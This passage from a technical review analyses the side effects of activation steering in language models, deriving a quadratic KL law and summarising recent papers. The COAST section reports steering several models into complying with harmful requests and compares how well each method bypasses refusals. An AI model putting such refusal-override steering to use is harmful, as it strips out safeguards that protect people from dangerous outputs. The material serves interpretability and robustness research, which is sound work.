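The text can also counteract the vector. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday topics while steering every generated token towards something irrelevant. Llama-3.3-70B, asked about probability and steered towards body positions, began by discussing standing and sitting. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the steering was still on. It recovered in this way in 3.8% of its answers, and four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. No restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without steering.

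Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths. Weak steering left little to correct, and strong steering led to repetition.

To find out what triggered the restarts, McKenzie and colleagues gave the beginnings of the off-topic answers to the same model without steering. The unsteered model corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50%. The off-topic text alone was therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the steering vector made recovery harder.

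McKenzie and colleagues also tested whether the on-topic text already in the answer explains why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. Under continued steering, answers scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance with no on-topic opening and 30.4 after one of matching length. The text after the model's own corrections scored 54.5, so on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. They consider internal resistance as one explanation for the rest, but selection may also contribute, because they chose episodes in which the correction had succeeded, while the continuations of the on-topic openings included failures.

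These results all make sense if each new token depends on both the vector and the text so far. The effect of a brief push at the start can last because the text it produced then influences later tokens in the same way. The context counteracts an irrelevant vector because the question and the visible mistake both make a return to the topic more likely. When the text already shows the intended behaviour, a vector that stays on pushes further in the same direction, which can cause overshoot even at a strength that suited the first few words.

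Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, reduced this problem by steering only the tokens that needed it. One of their methods measures each activation's position along the steering direction and moves it to a target only if it is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0 and a target of 4, activations at 1 and 5 stay where they are, and one at −3 moves to 4. A fixed vector long enough to move that activation to 4 would also move the other two to 8 and 12. In conversations of five to ten turns, fixed steering made the models repeat themselves a lot, both within and between answers. The selective methods caused much less repetition while keeping the intended behaviour.

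## What side effects does propagation predict, and are they found?

A steering vector passes through the same later layers on every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the intended behaviour. Its side effects depend on how strongly those layers and the output respond to the vector. For weak steering, the Jacobian gives a formula for the side effects' size.

### Why doubling the strength quadruples the side effect

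Let $J$ now be the Jacobian from the injection layer all the way to the logits. On an unrelated prompt, steering changes the logits by about $\delta = \alpha J v$. If $P$ is the original distribution over next tokens and $Q$ the steered one, the softmax formula gives

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \ln \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\delta}\big] - \mathbb{E}_P[\delta] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_P(\delta)$$

The averages and the variance run over next tokens, weighted by their original probabilities. Raising all logits equally has no effect, because the variance is then zero. Written with matrices, this is

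$$D \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,v^\top J^\top F J\,v, \qquad F = \text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

where $p$ lists the original probabilities. $F$ is the Fisher matrix of the output distribution, and it describes how much the distribution responds to each change in the logits.

The formula has no term proportional to $\alpha$, because the divergence is zero without steering and is never negative. Doubling the strength therefore doubles the intended shift in the logits but quadruples the side effect, as with the rise in cross-entropy described earlier. If a model gives two tokens equal probability and the vector changes the difference between their logits by 0.63, the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.05, and 0.20 at twice the strength. The exact values are 0.049 and 0.188.

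If the model gave one token a probability of 99%, the same shift of 0.63 would cause a divergence of only 0.002. Side effects should therefore be largest where the model spreads probability across several tokens.

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, provide a direct test, although they measured the divergence only as a safety check. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B texts that contradicted facts it had memorised, and steered it towards answering from the text. They added a difference of means at layer 21 of 28, at the last token. At a strength of 10, the KL divergence at that token was 0.019, which is enough to predict the rest:

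| Strength | Predicted KL | Measured KL | Measured KL, random vector | Answers from the text (of 137) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| 20 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 78 |
| 30 | 0.171 | 0.170 | 0.095 | 80 |
| 40 | 0.304 | 0.303 | 0.181 | 77 |

The agreement is close even though the strongest vector was almost 40% as long as a typical activation. Only a few blocks remained above the injection, so a vector added at an earlier layer might deviate more from the prediction, especially if it crosses the edge of an activation plateau. Some of the measured divergence may be the intended change rather than a side effect, but the random vectors, which had no intended effect, followed the same law.

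Raising the strength from 20 to 40 quadrupled the divergence without any benefit. Other abilities declined less at first. At a strength of 20, accuracy on two general knowledge tests fell from 42.3% to 40.0% and from 75.4% to 75.2%, and both drops were within about one standard error. The share of questions the model answered correctly from memory stayed near its original 31.6% up to a strength of 25, then fell to 29.8% at 30 and 28.2% at 40.

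### Which vectors should disturb the least?

Averaging the formula over unrelated prompts gives an expected side effect of $\frac{1}{2}\alpha^2 v^\top S v$, where $S = \mathbb{E}[J^\top F J]$. A direction that the later layers amplify on every prompt has a large side effect everywhere. If they amplify another direction just as much on relevant prompts but only a tenth as much on unrelated ones, its side effect on the unrelated prompts is a hundred times smaller, for example 0.0005 instead of 0.05.

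The average Jacobian can miss such directions because opposite responses on different prompts cancel out when averaged. $S$ avoids this by averaging squared responses.

One can also use $S$ to solve for the cleanest vector. If $g$ is the gradient of the target logit, the vector that raises this logit by 1 with the smallest expected side effect is

$$v^* = \frac{S^{-1}g}{g^\top S^{-1} g}$$

For example, let $g = (1, 1)$, and let $S$ have 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each of these vectors raises the target logit by 1:

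| Vector | Expected KL |
|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 0.450 |
| $(0.5, 0.5)$ | 0.125 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 0.050 |
| $(0.1, 0.9)$, the optimum | 0.045 |

The shortest of the four is $(0.5, 0.5)$, but its side effect is almost three times the minimum.

Another approach keeps the same vector but changes when to apply it. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) train a classifier at each layer to distinguish activations that need steering from neutral ones. They multiply the steering change at each token by the classifier's output, which is between 0 and 1. By the quadratic law, an output of 0.1 on an unrelated token should cut the side effect there to about 1% of its full size. In the paper's illustration, ordinary steering made a model mention pears whatever the prompt, while their method did so only when the prompt was about fruit. Their method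 also improved the trade-off between reducing toxicity and keeping general performance.

This supports the idea that steering has fewer side effects when it acts only in relevant contexts. It does not test whether a fixed vector could achieve the same by using a direction that later layers amplify selectively.

### COAST: a cost for each direction

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, solve a related problem without using any Jacobians. Their method, COAST, rescales the activation $h$ and the steering direction $d$ to length 1 and looks for a new activation $x$ that has a chosen cosine $\gamma$ with $d$:

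$$\min_x\,(x-h)^\top \Sigma\,(x-h) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x\| = 1,\;\; d^\top x = \gamma$$

Afterwards, it restores the activation's original length. The method is meant to protect the other features the activation represents. If $f$ is the direction of one such feature, steering changes the feature's value by $f^\top(x-h)$, and the average of the squared changes has the form above with $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[ff^\top]$. Since nobody has a complete list of features, Nguyen and colleagues instead use the second moment of the activations, $\mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$, which they estimate from 100,000 tokens of web text at each point where they steer. Moving along a direction is then penalized more heavily if activations usually have large components along it.

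If the cost function weighted every direction equally, the best solution would be to rotate $h$ straight towards $d$, a method known as Slerp. COAST starts from that solution and, in the experiments, takes a single gradient step to reduce the cost function.

The experiments steered four models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on six small benchmarks of 100 questions each. At the same rate of compliance, COAST was up to 20 points more accurate than plain addition. The comparison with Slerp isolates the contribution of the second-moment matrix. These are averages over a range of steering strengths, in percent:

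| Model | Compliance, Slerp | Compliance, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |

The matrix therefore made little difference, and most of the advantage over plain addition must come from features that COAST shares with Slerp. Both methods keep the activation's length, and both set each token's target by multiplying $\gamma$ by the absolute value of the token's current cosine with $d$. A token with a cosine of 0.1 can only end up between −0.1 and 0.1, so tokens unrelated to refusal barely move, whereas plain addition pushes them as hard as any others. Scaling the target in this way is much like gating, and it may be the main reason for the gain.

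### Can a metric at the injection layer replace downstream sensitivity?

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes where activations usually lie, while $S$ describes how a change affects the rest of the network. The two may be related, since random vectors with a realistic covariance had much more effect in GPT-2 than isotropic ones. Directions with large activations therefore seem to matter more on average. But activations can be large along a direction that has little effect on later layers, or small along one that has a large effect. In the Claude models, for example, the part of a concept vector that mattered most for swapping concepts made up only a small share of the vector.

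Using the wrong metric can be worse than using none. If the two values in $\Sigma$ from the earlier example were swapped, to 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, using it would give $(0.9, 0.1)$ and an actual side effect of 0.365, about eight times the minimum. Treating both directions equally would give $(0.5, 0.5)$ and a side effect of 0.125.

Nguyen and colleagues support their metric by reporting that, in Qwen2.5-14B, the calculated damage and accuracy had a correlation below −0.9 on each benchmark. However, the data points came from two steering methods at many different strengths. Stronger steering raises the calculated damage and lowers accuracy, so the squared length of the change alone might correlate just as well. Comparing changes of equal length that differ in their calculated damage would be more informative.

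One could also measure the downstream response directly by adding a candidate vector at low strength to a sample of unrelated prompts and averaging the resulting KL divergence. The quadratic law then predicts the divergence at higher strengths. This takes one steered run per prompt and requires neither $\Sigma$ nor an explicit Jacobian.

### Effect per unit of side effect

Billa defined steering efficiency as the rise in the target token's probability divided by the KL divergence on unrelated prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, the layers with the highest lens scores were far more efficient than the middle layer:

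| Family | Recommended layer | Efficiency there | Efficiency at layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 24 | 1.31 | 0.000 |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 0.84 | 0.094 |
| Word forms | 24 | 0.83 | 0.000 |
| Analogies | 24 | 0.42 | 0.000 |
| Geography | 25 | 0.28 | 0.000 |

Steering at a recommended layer can be more efficient and still disturb other prompts more. Dividing each effect by its efficiency gives the divergence, which for arithmetic is about 0.29 at layer 23, the recommended layer, and 0.06 at layer 13. The recommended layer therefore had more than four times the side effect. It was more efficient because steering there raised the target's probability by 0.239 instead of 0.006. The exact ratios are uncertain, since Billa's tables give different effects for the same family and layer (0.157 and 0.350 for sequences at layer 24, for example).

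The quadratic law also makes it hard to compare efficiency across concepts. The effect grows with the vector's length but the divergence grows with the square of the length, so short vectors look efficient even if they hardly steer. The vector for even and odd numbers had a length of 13.9, an effect of only 0.006 and an efficiency of 3.4. The vector for continents had a length of 112.5, an effect of 0.198 and an efficiency of 3.3. Dividing the square of the effect by the divergence removes this bias, at least for weak steering, and gives about 0.66 for continents and 0.02 for even and odd numbers.

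Across 27 concepts, the rank correlation between vector length and divergence was 0.96. Among the eight published examples with a divergence of at least 0.01, divergence grows roughly as length to the power 1.6, which is reasonably close to the predicted power of 2. However, this fit was made after the fact, and the vectors differ in direction as well as length. Gupta and Gupta changed only the steering strength, so their measurements are much stronger evidence.

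### Damage to ordinary answers

KL divergence doesn't measure whether an answer is still useful. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviours, including personality traits, personas such as pirates, and public figures. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers from 0 to 100. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering, and 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that were prompted instead. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

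These averages probably exaggerate the side effects of careful steering, because they include trials at every strength from 1 to 20. At the highest strengths, relevance and coherence were close to zero. The trend across strengths is more informative. The intended trait was strongest at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. This is roughly what we would expect if the side effect keeps growing after the benefit has levelled off. However, Bas and Novak did not test this prediction directly, because they did not measure how the later layers responded.

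Their experiment with a vegan persona fits another consequence of the quadratic law. Vectors made from more examples could be applied at higher strengths before quality collapsed, even though the raw difference between the two groups became smaller. A difference of means contains random noise, whose squared length is inversely proportional to the number of examples. Going from 10 examples to 100 should therefore cut the noise's side effect to a tenth without weakening the intended effect. Part of the apparent damage from steering may come from poorly estimated vectors.

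### When the steering direction overlaps with the task

Steering can even damage the task it is meant to improve. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A classifier could tell these "overthinking" errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, only 4.9 points better than always guessing the more common type of error. None of the 29 configurations of fixed linear steering that Liu tested on 1,273 questions reliably improved accuracy.

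The overthinking vector runs from the average activation for overthinking errors to the average for correct answers. About 88% of it lay along a shared direction that separates incorrect from correct answers in general. In a Qwen model, the overlap was about 85%. Liu interprets this as overlap with computation that the task needs. Some overlap is unavoidable because the vectors for all error types end at the same kind of correct answers. When Liu assigned the error types at random, the overlap was still 63%.

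The interventions are better evidence:

| Intervention | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add the shared direction | −12.1 |
| Remove the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Remove a random direction (average of ten) | +0.3 |

Later layers evidently depend on these directions more than on random ones. But overlap alone can't explain the results, since several steering methods that used vectors close to the shared direction left accuracy almost unchanged. Liu also acknowledges that the overthinking direction may be necessary for correct reasoning, rather than a separate error signal that overlaps with it. Measuring how later layers respond to each direction before steering would have made this a real test of propagation.

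Liu suggests that overlap might help predict which vectors can steer, and offers refusal as a contrast, since steering worked there and 99.9% of the refusal vector lay outside the shared direction. This is weak support, as Liu partly recognises by calling it a comparison of two points and not a validated predictor. A random vector with 4,096 coordinates would also lie almost entirely outside the shared direction, yet random vectors seldom steer anything useful. Low overlap with a task might predict that a vector won't damage that task, but it can't show that the vector will have the intended effect.

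A small trained network that calculated a different correction for each activation did somewhat better than fixed vectors. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. The gain is small, and this was one of many interventions Liu tried, but the result fits the prediction that steering should do less harm when it depends on the context.
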